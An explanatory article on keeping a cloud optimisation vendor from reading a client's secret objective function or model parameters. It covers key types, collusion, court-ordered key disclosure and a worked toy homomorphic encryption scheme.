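# Encrypted computation in the cloud: keeping a vendor that holds keys from reading an objective function or a model's parameters

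## What is the arrangement, and what is it meant to hide?

Encrypted computation is a group of techniques that let a computer work on data without letting the people who run the computer read it. Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk or a message on a network. Encrypted computation also protects data while a program is using it, which matters most when the program runs on somebody else's machines. The usual candidates are firms and hospitals that rent computing power or buy analysis from a specialist.

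A manufacturer that grows sugar crystals, for example, might want better settings for its cooling tanks. It employs no optimisation specialists, so it hires an outside vendor, whose software runs in a rented cloud. The software looks for the settings that minimise an objective function, the function that an optimisation minimises or maximises. Here, the function represents the trade-off between energy costs and spoiled batches or crystals of the wrong size. A rival who read it could work out what the plant pays for power and how many defects it tolerates, so the manufacturer treats it as a trade secret and wants to hide it from both the vendor and the cloud's operator. One proposed answer is to encrypt everything sent to the cloud and give the vendor only keys. This hides the function from the vendor only if those keys let it compute on the encrypted values without being able to read them.

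The manufacturer is invented, but firms in its position are common. *Empowering Manufacturers with Privacy-Preserving AI Tools* (Ji, Shorland and colleagues, 2025) describes work with a maker of food crystals whose staff counted crystals in microscope images by hand. Researchers wrote software to do the counting, a Harvard laboratory supplied the data-sharing platform, and the analysis ran on an Amazon server. The paper reports that small and medium-sized firms make up 98% of US manufacturing, and that such firms lack their own data analysts but hesitate to show proprietary data to outsiders. In process control, *Confidential FRIT via Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) describes a business model called Control as a Service, in which a plant's control functions are hosted in the cloud and engineers update them remotely. *Safety and Security* (Holaza, Kalúz and colleagues, 2026) explains that plants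 have a motive for secrecy because their profit and the stability of their processes depend heavily on how well they control those processes.

### Who wants what hidden from whom

The owner is whoever the objective, the parameters and the data belong to, in this case the manufacturer. Parameters are the numbers that determine what a model or an objective does, such as a neural network's weights. The vendor supplies the optimisation service and holds some of the keys. The cloud operator runs the machines and may be the same firm as the vendor.

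| Asset | In the sugar plant | Whose it is | Who should not read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Temperatures, crystal counts | Owner | Vendor, cloud operator |
| Objective | The trade-off between energy, spoilage and crystal size | Owner | Vendor, cloud operator |
| Parameters | The numbers inside the objective and inside any model of the process | Owner | Vendor, cloud operator |
| Results | The recommended settings | Owner | Vendor, cloud operator |
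| Code | The vendor's search method | Vendor | Cloud operator, perhaps the owner |

The last row is easy to overlook. *Private Outsourced Bayesian Optimization* (Kharkovskii, Dai and Low, 2020) describes a hospital that can afford an expensive test for only some of its patients and asks an AI company to choose them. The hospital will not release its records, and the company will not reveal its algorithm. The hospital therefore scrambles the records in a way that roughly preserves the distances between them. The company picks a scrambled record, and the hospital looks up the real patient, performs the test and sends back the result in readable form. The paper assumes that the result is not sensitive, which is reasonable for a test score with no name attached. The assumption fails for the sugar manufacturer, because the numbers sent back to the vendor are values of the secret objective.

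Ownership can also be divided differently. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), deals with AI services in which one company owns the model, a customer owns the data and a third firm hosts both. Each party treats the other two as possible attackers. The host also wants to be able to assure the others that it cannot read the model or the data. The sugar plant's case is simpler in one respect, since the objective and the data have the same owner.

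### A one-variable example

A very small objective is enough to show where the secrets sit. Let x be a cooling setting, and let the manufacturer's objective be

f(x) = ½·4·x² − 12x.

The secret parameters are 4 and −12. The slope of the curve, 4x − 12, is zero at x = 3, where f reaches its minimum of −18, so the recommended setting is 3.

This is the one-variable case of a standard form, ½xᵀQx + cᵀx, in which x and c are lists of numbers and Q is a square table of them. Here Q is 4 and c is −12. *Cloud-based Quadratic Optimization with Partially Homomorphic Encryption* (Alexandru, Gatsis and colleagues, 2018) uses the same form, with added constraints on x, and notes that it appears often in control and machine learning. In that paper's set-up, the cloud has access to Q, while c is kept private by a number of small devices. The manufacturer wants to hide Q as well, so neither 4 nor −12 should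 reach the cloud in a form that anyone there can read.

### The gap that ordinary encryption leaves

The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from an industry body that promotes hardware protection, distinguishes data at rest, in transit and in use. The number 4, for example, is ciphertext (encrypted data) on the cloud's disk and on the network. But an ordinary program multiplies readable numbers, so to multiply the 4 by x², it first decrypts the 4 into memory as plaintext. Whoever controls the machine can then copy that memory.

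Even when data is encrypted at rest and in transit, a cloud provider can read the memory of its customers' virtual machines without restriction, according to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. *Securing machine learning models* (Goss, Jackson and Skryzalin, 2020) describes how an administrator would exploit this. Even if the parameters are encrypted on disk, he can run the program on inputs he chooses and watch what appears in memory.

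One way to close the gap is homomorphic encryption, which lets the cloud compute on encrypted inputs without decrypting them. The answer is also encrypted, and only the holder of the decryption key can open it. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) allows both addition and multiplication of ciphertexts, which are enough to build up any function. But the method is slow, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that it was not yet mature enough to run AI models at the scale and performance that such services need. Holaza and colleagues did, however, run a small controller under FHE on laboratory equipment. Homomorphic encryption also does not, by itself, prove that the cloud carried out the calculation the owner asked for.

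The other way is to decrypt only inside an enclave, a part of a processor or virtual machine that hardware seals off from the machine's operator. Most enclaves are now whole virtual machines, according to the Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026). Before the owner releases a key, the hardware signs an attestation, a statement of which code is running inside. The consortium does not count an arrangement without this check as confidential computing. Enclaves run far faster than FHE, but the owner has to trust the chip's manufacturer and every program inside the enclave. ANSSI concludes that enclaves make attacks harder but are still not secure enough against targeted, active attacks by a hostile administrator.

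### Four things that "hiding the function" can mean

When a vendor promises that it "cannot see the function", "the function" can mean the values, the formula, the function's behaviour or the program code. A technique that protects one of these may leave another exposed.

Hiding the values means keeping x, 4, −12 and the answer 3 unreadable. Encryption does this best, though designs often encrypt only some of them. Holaza and colleagues note that most earlier encrypted controllers used Paillier's scheme, a simpler relative of FHE, so their designers had to choose between encrypting the measurements and encrypting the controller.

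Hiding the formula means concealing which operations the cloud performs. Even if every value in f is encrypted, the operator runs the program and can see that it squares something, multiplies twice and combines the results. Dyer, Dyer and Xu (2019), in *Practical Homomorphic Encryption Over the Integers for Secure Computation in the Cloud*, accept that a snooper in their scenario may deduce the operations, and consider this leak far too weak to endanger the inputs. But they are concerned with protecting the data, while the manufacturer wants to protect the function.

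Goss and colleagues argue that a model's description is not sensitive until somebody combines it with the parameters. This is surely right for f, since nobody can keep the idea of a quadratic secret. It is less convincing for an objective with forty terms, because a rival could learn from the list of terms alone what the plant measures and what it penalises. Holaza and colleagues want to hide the controller's structure as well as its coefficients. Their original control rule divides the plant's possible states into regions and applies a different formula in each, and some earlier schemes had to reveal those regions to a server. They replace the rule with a single polynomial that approximates it and encrypt the polynomial's coefficients, so the cloud never handles the regions.

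Hiding the functional distribution is another, separate aim. This working term, which is not standard in cryptography, means how a function's outputs spread over the inputs on which its owner uses it. It describes what the function does rather than how it is written. If the plant uses whole-number settings from 0 to 6, f gives 0, −10, −16, −18, −16, −10 and 0. The formula 2(x − 3)² − 18 looks different but gives the same list. A rival with the list can pick the best setting and see how much worse the others are without knowing either formula.

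The list also reveals the parameters. Someone who knows only that the objective has the form ½qx² + cx can find q and c from two of its values. For example, f(1) = −10 and f(2) = −16 give the equations ½q + c = −10 and 2q + 2c = −16, so q = 4 and c = −12. The recommended setting alone reveals less, because a minimum at 3 shows only that c = −3q, which holds for q = 4 and c = −12 but also for q = 1 and c = −3.

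Encrypting the calculation cannot prevent this, because the leak comes from the correct answers themselves. Alexandru and colleagues make the same reservation about cryptographic protocols in general, noting that even if a protocol reveals only its output, the output may reveal the inputs. Goss and colleagues aim only for a black box, which shows an adversary its answers and as little else as possible, and they warn that an adversary with enough inputs and outputs can still closely reconstruct most machine learning models. Protecting the functional distribution therefore depends on controlling who receives readable answers and how many they receive. An owner who alone holds the decryption key can keep the distribution from the vendor and the cloud operator, provided that the results do not leak some other way.

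Limiting access to code means controlling who may read, run or change the program. The Confidential Computing Consortium requires every enclave to protect code against tampering, but keeping the code secret is optional. ANSSI says that enclaves do not ensure secrecy, because the processor needs readable code to start from. However, a small readable program can fetch further code from encrypted storage. In a design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the program in the enclave contains no secrets, so all parties can audit it, and the secret model arrives separately as encrypted data. A manufacturer with a secret objective should do the same and keep the numbers 4 and −12 out of the program text.

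### Against whom

A claim of secrecy also depends on what the other parties are willing to do. The mildest assumption is that they are honest-but-curious, or "semi-honest", meaning that they follow the protocol but try to learn all they can from what they see. Alexandru and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that a cloud provider that tampered with its customers' computations would lose those customers. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell regard security under this assumption as a weak guarantee, suited mainly to preventing accidental leaks and to parties who essentially trust each other.

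A malicious adversary departs from the protocol whenever that helps. A malicious cloud operator could feed the program false inputs, and a malicious vendor could ship software that copies the objective into a log file. When Aumann and Lindell wrote, protocols that protected against such adversaries were usually too inefficient to use. They proposed a middle category, the covert adversary, who cheats only if he is unlikely to get caught, and they thought it described companies with reputations to lose well. In their basic protocol, one party prepares two scrambled copies of the computation and the other opens one at random to inspect it, which exposes a cheat half the time. With ten copies, the chance rises to nine in ten. Detection does little to protect a trade secret, because a rival who has read the objective still knows it, even though getting caught may end the contract.

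Collusion means that two parties pool what they hold. A vendor with only the decryption key and a cloud operator with only the ciphertexts can read nothing separately, but together they can read everything. If the vendor and the cloud operator are the same firm, two departments need only share a file. Some designs assume that the parties will not collude. For example, several of the earlier encrypted controllers that Holaza and colleagues review needed a second server that would not collude with the first.

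The law can compel even an honest party to give up a secret. ANSSI places attackers who can coerce suppliers in the same class as a dishonest chip manufacturer, and enclaves are not designed to resist that class. For firms that only hold keys, the risk is more ordinary. In January 2026, TechRepublic's *Microsoft Shared BitLocker Keys With FBI, Raising Privacy Fears* (2026) reported that Microsoft had given the FBI recovery keys for three laptops protected by BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows. The FBI had a valid warrant, and Microsoft had the keys because it stored copies in its cloud. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft is Giving the FBI BitLocker Keys* (2026) notes that users can keep these keys on their own device, but that Microsoft recommends storing them on its servers for convenience. Microsoft receives about twenty such requests a year, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft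 Gave BitLocker Encryption Keys To The FBI, Report Claims*, and in many cases it cannot help because the user never stored a key with it. A vendor that keeps a decryption key for the manufacturer's objective is open to the same kind of order.

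## What can a vendor do with the keys it holds?

How much a court or a dishonest employee could get from a vendor that "holds only keys" depends on the kind of key. The vendor may be unable to read the objective, able to read it as soon as someone sends it a file, or able to decide who else reads it.

### Keys for computing, reading and unlocking

An evaluation key lets its holder compute on ciphertexts but not read them. Suppose the manufacturer encrypts the parameters 4 and −12 and a trial setting of 3, and gives the vendor only an evaluation key. The vendor can produce a ciphertext of f(3) = −18, but it can't read the inputs or the answer, even if it keeps a copy of every ciphertext. It has to return the result to the manufacturer for decryption. The vendor therefore can't see the values that a search method normally uses to choose the next setting.

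A decryption key opens every ciphertext made for it, so a vendor that holds one must never obtain any of those ciphertexts. This depends on limiting the vendor's access, which the encryption itself cannot do. Limiting access is difficult because the vendor's software runs next to the ciphertexts, and its engineers may read the logs, restore the backups or administer the cloud account. If the vendor obtains even one ciphertext of −12, it can read the −12. Changing the key afterwards does not protect copies made earlier, because the old key still opens them.

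Storage services commonly encrypt each file under its own data key, encrypt ("wrap") that data key under a wrapping key, and keep the wrapped data key beside the file. A program that needs the file asks the holder of the wrapping key to unwrap the data key. The holder may never handle the file itself, but it decides who can read it, so the file's secrecy depends on the holder's rule for releasing keys. The rule might require, for instance, that the program first prove by attestation which code it is running, but a vendor that can change the rule can release the data key to itself.

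The owner can also keep every secret key, and Dyer and colleagues design for this case. Since the owner encrypts the data and decrypts the answer, one secret key is enough and nobody has to distribute it. The vendor can still supply the program. But if the owner loses the key, the data can't be recovered, and many firms would rather not take that risk. Microsoft writes in its policy on government requests for data that even its largest business customers usually prefer that Microsoft keep their keys.

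The table shows what the vendor and the cloud operator could read in each case, assuming nobody breaks the encryption itself. "Everything" means the objective, the parameters and the data.

| Who holds what | Vendor alone | Cloud operator alone | Vendor and operator together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner: all secret keys. Operator: ciphertexts | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Owner: decryption key. Vendor: evaluation key. Operator: ciphertexts | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
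| Vendor: decryption key. Operator: ciphertexts | Nothing, until it obtains a ciphertext | Nothing | Everything |
| Vendor: wrapping key. Operator: encrypted files and wrapped data keys | Nothing, until it obtains a file and its wrapped key | Whatever the vendor unlocks on the operator's machines | Everything |
| Owner: wrapping key. Vendor's ordinary program runs on the operator's machines | Whatever the owner unlocks | Whatever the owner unlocks | Whatever the owner unlocks |
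| Owner and vendor: one share each of the decryption key. Operator: ciphertexts | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, unless the owner helps to decrypt |

The table leaves out pairs that include the owner, who is allowed to read all of this anyway. An owner who colluded with the operator could at most obtain the vendor's code, and one who colluded with the vendor would get only ciphertexts of his own data from the operator. These pairs become dangerous when the same cloud also holds a second customer's data.

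### A key holder that sees only masked numbers

The arrangement in the third row of the table, in which the vendor has the decryption key and someone else has the ciphertexts, can work. Nikolaenko, Weinsberg and colleagues published a working design of this kind in 2013, in *Privacy-Preserving Ridge Regression on Hundreds of Millions of Records*. Many users send encrypted records to an "Evaluator", which runs the computation. A separate "crypto service provider" holds the decryption key. In the manufacturer's case, the cloud operator would be the evaluator and the vendor would be the key holder.

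Ridge regression fits a line y ≈ βx to a set of records by choosing the β that minimises the sum of the squared errors (y − βx)² plus a penalty λβ², which discourages large coefficients. This β solves Aβ = b, where A is the sum of all the x² plus λ, and b is the sum of all the xy. (With several features per record, A becomes a square table and b a list.) Suppose three users all have x = 1, with y = 3, 4 and 5, and let λ be 1. Then A = 4, b = 12 and β = 3. Ridge regression minimises a quadratic, as the sugar plant does, and the numbers in this example are the same as the plant's.

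Both A and b are sums, which an additively homomorphic scheme such as Paillier's can compute efficiently. The scheme cannot do the division, so Nikolaenko and colleagues use a garbled circuit for that step. A garbled circuit is a scrambled version of a program that one party prepares and another runs. Every wire in the circuit has two random labels, one for 0 and one for 1. Every gate is a small table of encrypted labels. Someone with one label for each of a gate's input wires can decrypt exactly one entry, which gives the label for the output wire. The party running the circuit works through it gate by gate and learns what the labels stand for only at the final output.

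The faster of their two protocols goes as follows:

1. The key holder creates a decryption key and a matching public key, with which anybody can encrypt. It also prepares the garbled circuit.
2. The evaluator picks two random masks, say 517 and 268. It gets the circuit labels for them by oblivious transfer, a protocol in which the key holder supplies the right labels without finding out which ones it supplied.
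3. Each user encrypts x² and xy under the public key, sends them to the evaluator and can then go offline. The evaluator adds up the ciphertexts and adds λ, which gives it encryptions of 4 and 12.
4. The evaluator adds the masks to the encrypted sums and sends them to the key holder, which decrypts 521 and 280 and returns the circuit labels for those two numbers.
5. The evaluator runs the circuit. Inside it, the masks come off again, and the circuit solves 4β = 12 and outputs β = 3 in readable form.

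The key holder reads only 521 and 280. It can infer practically nothing about 4 and 12 from them, as long as the evaluator draws its masks from a much wider range than that of the sums. If the masks ranged only from 0 to 9, the key holder could infer from a decrypted 13 that A was at least 4. The evaluator sees ciphertexts, its own masks, random-looking labels and the final β.

That last item would be a problem for the manufacturer, since here β is the recommended setting, which the cloud operator is not supposed to read. Nikolaenko and colleagues set out to hide the records and publish the model. For the sugar plant, the circuit could add one more mask, known only to the manufacturer, before it outputs the result.

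Even with masking, the key holder must also check what it is decrypting. A malicious evaluator could discard all but one record and run the regression on that. With only the first user's record, β is 1.5, and anyone who knows that x and λ are both 1 can work out that y = 3. Nikolaenko and colleagues therefore describe an extension in which the key holder refuses to decrypt until the evaluator proves that its sums include everyone on an approved list. The proof does not reveal the records, but it makes the amount of data sent to the key holder grow with the number of users.

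The key holder could cheat too, by garbling a circuit for the wrong function. The evaluator can catch this by computing Aβ − b under encryption and having the key holder decrypt a masked version. Aβ − b must be close to zero when β is correct (here, 4·3 − 12 = 0). The prototype contained neither safeguard and assumed that both parties were honest-but-curious.

There is no safeguard against collusion. If the two parties pool what they have, they can decrypt every user's individual upload as well as the sums. From x² = 1 and xy = 3 they can recover the first user's record, apart from its sign. Nikolaenko and colleagues call the assumption that the two do not collude "an inherent requirement". It is inherent in this division of labour, but they acknowledge that FHE does not need it when the owner keeps the decryption key. They rejected FHE because it was too slow for their purpose.

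On a single 1.9 GHz server, their system took 52 minutes to add up the encrypted records of 10 million users with 20 features each, and 8.75 hours for 100 million users. Doing the additions for 10 million users in a garbled circuit would have taken more than three days. The solving step does not depend on the number of users. On 24 real datasets, the largest with 9,822 records, it took between 2 seconds and a little over 5 minutes, and the key holder sent the evaluator between 2 and 271 megabytes.

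These times somewhat understate how long the design would take in practice, because both parties ran on the same machine, with little network delay, and the measurements left out the users' own work. The 1,024-bit Paillier keys are also shorter than current standards accept, and longer keys would slow the additions. However, *Privacy-Preserving Ridge Regression Without Garbled Circuits* (Joye, 2017) replaced the garbled circuit, the main bottleneck, with homomorphic encryption alone.

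### Several customers on one cloud

In Nikolaenko and colleagues' system, all users encrypt under one key and must trust its holder not to collude with the evaluator. A more attractive system would let each customer keep its own key while the cloud could still combine their data. In *On the Impossibility of Cryptography Alone for Privacy-Preserving Cloud Computing*, van Dijk and Juels (2010) proved that no cryptographic protocol can offer this in general.

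They begin with a single client, who supplies the data and is the only one to receive the answer. FHE is enough for this case, and their example is a program that prepares a tax return without the cloud learning anyone's income. With several clients, each one must be able to attach a policy to its ciphertexts, stating which functions the cloud may compute on them and who may read the result. For instance, the manufacturer might allow a supplier of cooling equipment to learn f(3) and nothing else. The cloud would then have to turn ciphertexts under the manufacturer's key into a ciphertext under the supplier's key, and be able to do so only for the permitted function. The two firms could not share a key, because the supplier could then decrypt 4 and −12 directly.

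The proof is by contradiction. Suppose such a protocol exists. For any program g, the manufacturer can encrypt the text of g as its private input, with a policy that permits only running g on an input x chosen by the cloud and encrypting the answer for the supplier. If the cloud and the supplier collude, they can combine everything they hold, including the supplier's decryption key, into one package. Anyone with the package can run g on any input and read the answer but, by assumption, learns nothing else about g. The package is therefore a perfectly obfuscated version of g, one that reveals only what g's answers reveal. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can obfuscate all programs this way, so the protocol cannot exist.

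This result is about a whole class of functions. It rules out a method that works for every program, but not methods that work for particular ones, and van Dijk and Juels point to several. The proof does not show that a quadratic objective, for example, cannot be protected.

It also depends on specific assumptions about the cloud and its clients. The clients have little computing power and may go offline indefinitely after uploading their data. The cloud is a single entity that must learn nothing. The clients do not trust one another, and any of them might collude with the cloud. Relaxing one of these assumptions can be enough to change the result. In *On-the-Fly Multiparty Computation on the Cloud via Multikey Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, López-Alt, Tromer and Vaikuntanathan (2014) let the cloud compute on data from users it selects as it goes along, but those users must come back online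 at the end to decrypt the result together. López-Alt and colleagues note that the work required of these users does not grow with the complexity of the function or the number of users in the system.

Van Dijk and Juels suggest that clients could instead spread their data over several providers that compute jointly. This works if most of the providers are honest, but its general form was impractically slow when van Dijk and Juels wrote their paper. They are less enthusiastic about another option, tamper-resistant hardware, because people have broken it with cheap equipment, and even hardware that works as intended does not protect against faults in the software it runs.

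A manufacturer with one objective and its own data is a single client, so the theorem does not apply to it. Dyer and colleagues limit themselves to single clients for this reason. The theorem would matter if the vendor wanted to compare twenty plants owned by competitors. It would also matter if the manufacturer wanted the cloud to limit how many answers other people receive, which is sensible when two values of f are enough to work out its parameters. Such a limit depends on what the cloud has already released. Van Dijk and Juels treat these history-dependent policies as a separate class and conclude that they need a trustworthy computer in the cloud. Without one, an operator could restore an old copy of the system in which the count of released answers is still zero. An owner who decrypts all the results can count them himself, so he does not need the cloud to do it.

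### Splitting the decryption key

If it is too dangerous for one party to hold the decryption key, several parties can each hold a share of it. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls an operation, such as decryption, a "threshold scheme" when several parties carry it out together and each has only a share of the secret key.

The vendor and the manufacturer can decrypt together without ever assembling the key. Suppose the secret key is 7, and the vendor holds a share of 3 and the manufacturer a share of 4. A ciphertext of the number 4 is the pair (10, 74), because 74 = 10·7 + 4. The vendor computes 10·3 = 30, and the manufacturer computes 10·4 = 40. Subtracting both from 74 leaves 4, the original number. This toy example is insecure, because anyone who sees the 30 can divide it by 10 to get the vendor's share. To prevent this, real schemes use long lists of numbers and add random noise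 to each contribution.

*Multiparty Computation with Low Communication, Computation and Interaction via Threshold FHE* (Asharov, Jain and colleagues, 2012) describes a protocol in which the parties jointly generate one public key for FHE and a secret key that exists only as shares, so no single party ever has a complete key that could be stolen or handed over.

How much splitting the key helps depends on who holds the shares. If the vendor and the cloud operator hold the only two, they can still collude to decrypt. If every decryption needs a share that only the manufacturer has, the other two can't decrypt without it, but if that share is lost, no one can. A scheme in which any two of three holders can decrypt still works after one share is lost, but it also lets the vendor and, say, an escrow firm decrypt without the manufacturer's knowledge.

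Like Nikolaenko and colleagues' key holder, share holders also have to check what they are helping to decrypt before they answer a request, because a ciphertext of the recommended setting looks just like a ciphertext of −12.

NIST has not yet standardized threshold decryption for FHE. In January, NIST (2026) published the final version of its *First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, which asks designers for specifications, reference implementations and performance tests. FHE is one of the categories. The process was still at the preview stage in the autumn, with 24 preview talks scheduled for 30 September and three days in October.

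### Customer-managed keys

Cloud firms commonly sell a simpler arrangement called "bring your own key" or "customer-managed keys". The customer keeps the wrapping key in a key service that it controls, and the provider has to send that service a request whenever it needs to open a file. The customer can log the requests, refuse them, or destroy the key, which makes the stored data permanently unreadable.

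This lets the customer cut off the provider's access to the data. Until the customer does so, the provider can still read the data, because an ordinary program needs plaintext to work on. The cutoff can also be delayed. The messaging service Slack, for example, keeps unwrapped data keys in memory for five minutes to reduce the number of requests, so a withdrawn key may keep working for a few minutes.

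Microsoft's Double Key Encryption is stricter because opening a document takes two keys, one held by Microsoft and one by the customer. Microsoft's services cannot read the document, so they also cannot search it, let several people edit it together, or run Microsoft's AI assistant on it. The manufacturer would face the same choice. A customer-managed wrapping key protects its stored objective between runs and after the contract ends, but during a run the vendor's program must either get the readable numbers or work under FHE or inside an enclave.

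### What a court can obtain

A warrant can combine what two parties hold, even if they would never collude. In the BitLocker case, the FBI held three encrypted drives and used a warrant to get the recovery keys from Microsoft. O'Connor reports in *Guam PUA fraud case* that seven people are accused of conspiring to defraud Guam's pandemic unemployment programme of $1.9 million. By 30 January 2026, the government had finished reviewing the data extracted from the drives, and the FBI had given copies to the lawyers of two defendants. According to O'Connor, Forbes broke the story and described it as the first known case of Microsoft giving such a key to law enforcement.

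Microsoft could comply because Windows 11 stores the recovery key in the user's Microsoft account by default, as Windows Central's *Microsoft confirms it will give the FBI your Windows PC data encryption* explains. Windows Central also notes that other companies, such as Meta, encrypt the keys they store so that only the user can open them. A vendor that kept a backup of the manufacturer's key could do the same.

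Microsoft states in its policy that it does not provide any government with "our encryption keys". On the same page, it says that in most cases it stores its customers' encryption keys by default. The promise is compatible with the Guam case only if "our" covers Microsoft's own keys and excludes the ones it keeps for customers. Microsoft is clearer about keys that customers hold themselves, saying that it keeps no copies of them.

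Moving the key abroad offers limited protection. The CLOUD Act, a US law, lets law enforcement compel US-based providers to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored. The owner may not hear about the disclosure. In the second half of 2022, 28% of the US legal demands that Microsoft received came with a secrecy order. But orders that reach business customers' content are rare. In the first half of 2023, Microsoft received 172 requests worldwide concerning business cloud accounts and had to disclose content in 28 cases.

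A vendor that holds only an evaluation key has nothing that would help a court read the manufacturer's objective. If the vendor holds the decryption key, the authorities need one order for the vendor and another for the cloud operator, or a single order if the two are the same firm. Splitting the key among firms in different countries forces the authorities to obtain several orders. If the manufacturer alone holds the decryption key, the authorities have to request it from the manufacturer, so the manufacturer at least knows about the demand.

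## How can a cloud compute on numbers it cannot read, and at what cost?

If the manufacturer alone keeps the decryption key, the cloud has to do all its arithmetic on ciphertexts. Most FHE schemes allow this by adding a large random mask and a small random error to each number. Someone with the key can subtract the mask and round away the error, but to anyone else the ciphertext looks like random numbers.

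### A scheme small enough to work by hand

Let the secret key be s = 7, and do all arithmetic modulo 1000. This means adding or subtracting thousands until the result lies between 0 and 999. To encrypt a message m, a whole number from 0 to 9, pick a random number a and a small error e, and store the pair

(a, 7a + 100m + e) mod 1000.

The manufacturer encrypts 2 with a = 123 and e = 3. The second entry is 861 + 200 + 3 = 1064, or 64 modulo 1000, so the ciphertext is (123, 64). It encrypts 3 with a = 456 and e = −2 and gets (456, 490). The cloud adds the two pairs entry by entry, which requires no key, and returns (579, 554). The manufacturer decrypts by subtracting 7 times the first entry from the second, which gives 554 − 4053 = −3499, or 501 modulo 1000. It then divides by 100 and rounds to get 5.

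This works because both masks are multiples of the same secret, so 7·579 removes both at once. The cloud can also multiply an encrypted number by a number it knows by multiplying both entries by that known number.

| Step | Ciphertext | Value before rounding | Message | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt 2 | (123, 64) | 203 | 2 | 3 |
| Encrypt 3 | (456, 490) | 298 | 3 | −2 |
| Add the two | (579, 554) | 501 | 5 | 1 |
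| Multiply the first by a known 4 | (492, 256) | 812 | 8 | 12 |

The error, usually called noise, is what makes the scheme secure. Without it, the ciphertext of 2 would be (123, 61). A rival who knew that the message was 2 could subtract 200 and get 123·s = 861 modulo 1000, whose only solution is s = 7. With the noise, he knows only that 123·s is close to 864. If errors range from −5 to 5, eleven keys fit, including 7, 194, 381 and 568. A second known message would let him find the key here, because he can test all eleven. A real secret key consists of thousands of numbers, so there are too many possible keys to test. Solving the equations by elimination, as taught in school, also fails, because multiplying and adding the equations increases the errors until they hide the answer.

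But noise also limits how much the cloud can compute. Neighbouring messages lie 100 apart, so decryption goes wrong once the total error passes 50. If the cloud adds sixteen encryptions of 0, each with an error of 3, the total error is 48 and the manufacturer correctly reads 0. With a seventeenth, the total is 51 and the manufacturer reads 1. The cloud can't see the noise, so whoever designs the computation has to work out beforehand how large it could become.

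### Why multiplication is harder

The plant's objective, ½·4·x² − 12x, requires the cloud to multiply encrypted numbers by each other. Decrypting a pair (a, b) means computing b − as, so the cloud needs the product of two such expressions:

(b₁ − a₁s)(b₂ − a₂s) = b₁b₂ − (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)s + a₁a₂s².

The cloud has every a and b, so it can compute b₁b₂, a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ and a₁a₂ without s. These three numbers form the new ciphertext.

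For the messages 2 and 3, the product decrypts to 203 × 298 = 60,494. The right answer, 6, is now multiplied by 10,000 instead of 100, and the error has grown to 494. Modulo 1000, the 60,000 disappears and only the error is left, so the scheme needs a larger modulus. With a modulus of 1,000,000 and the same random choices, the two ciphertexts are (123, 1064) and (456, 3490). Their product is (713360, 914454, 56088), which decrypts to 60,494. Dividing by 10,000 and rounding gives 6.

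To get the factor back to 100, the cloud divides all three numbers by 100, rounds them and reduces the modulus to 10,000. The result, (7134, 9145, 561), decrypts to 608, which still gives 6 when divided by 100 and rounded. The error is now 8, but the modulus is a hundred times smaller. One more multiplication would raise the factor to 10,000 again, which would erase the message because the modulus is also 10,000.

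The size of the starting modulus therefore fixes how many multiplications the cloud can do one after another. Cryptographers call these steps levels. Written as x(2x − 12), the objective takes two levels, one to multiply 2 by x and one to multiply the bracket by x. Computing x⁸ takes three, because the cloud can square three times in a row. A larger modulus provides more levels, but with the same noise it also makes the key easier to find. The designer has to compensate with a longer key, which slows every operation.

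The product also has three entries instead of two, and further multiplications would lengthen it again. The cloud uses the evaluation key to fold the third entry into the other two. This key contains an encryption of s² (here, 49) under s itself, split into pieces to keep the noise down. The folding step, called relinearisation, takes much longer than an addition.

### Refreshing a worn-out ciphertext

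The mathematician Craig Gentry found a way around the limit on levels in 2009, some thirty years after cryptographers first posed the problem. Decryption removes noise because it rounds. The cloud can't be allowed to see the decrypted data, so in Gentry's method, called bootstrapping, it runs decryption as an encrypted computation whose result stays encrypted.

For this, the manufacturer adds an encryption of its secret key, 7, to the evaluation key. The cloud takes a worn-out ciphertext such as (579, 554) and treats 579 and 554 as ordinary known numbers. Using the encrypted 7 in place of s, it computes 554 − 579·s, reduces the result modulo 1000 and rounds it to the nearest hundred. The result is a new encryption of 5. The rounding removes the old noise, so the new ciphertext contains only the noise that this calculation added. As long as that leaves room for one more multiplication, the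 cloud can keep computing indefinitely.

Bootstrapping takes a lot of computation because reducing and rounding are hard to do with only additions and multiplications. Gentry and Shai Halevi's first implementation took about 30 minutes for each basic operation on a single bit. Bootstrapping now takes 20 milliseconds on a TPU, Google's AI chip, according to *HEIR Fully Homomorphic Machine Learning with a Universal Compiler*, and it refreshes a whole list of numbers at once.

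### CKKS and approximate numbers

Most encrypted machine learning uses CKKS, a scheme that Jung Hee Cheon and three colleagues proposed in 2016 and that bears their initials. It closely resembles the toy scheme, with polynomials in place of single numbers. Kun (2026), in *CKKS — Addition and Multiplication*, describes a ciphertext as a pair of polynomials (c₀, c₁), where c₁ is random and

c₀ = −c₁·s + m + e.

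Decryption computes c₀ + c₁·s, which leaves the message plus the error. The coefficients of the secret polynomial s are all −1, 0 or 1. Decryption multiplies any rounding errors in c₁ by s, so small coefficients limit how much those errors grow.

CKKS leaves the error in the result as a small inaccuracy, like a rounding error. The toy scheme rounds 501 to exactly 5, while CKKS would return 5.01. This is acceptable for neural networks and for most factory measurements, which are approximate anyway, but CKKS would be a poor choice for bank balances. Bootstrapping in CKKS restores the levels but, unlike in the toy scheme, can't recover lost precision. Decrypted results also still contain traces of the noise, so an owner who shares them may expose the secret key.

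One CKKS ciphertext holds a list of numbers, and each operation applies to every entry. The manufacturer could encrypt the settings 0 to 6 together, and the cloud would return the seven objective values, (0, −10, −16, −18, −16, −10, 0), in encrypted form, using the same two levels that one setting needs. A ciphertext has room for roughly 32,000 numbers, so testing thousands of settings takes no more computation than testing one. This technique, called packing, accounts for much of the speed of modern systems.

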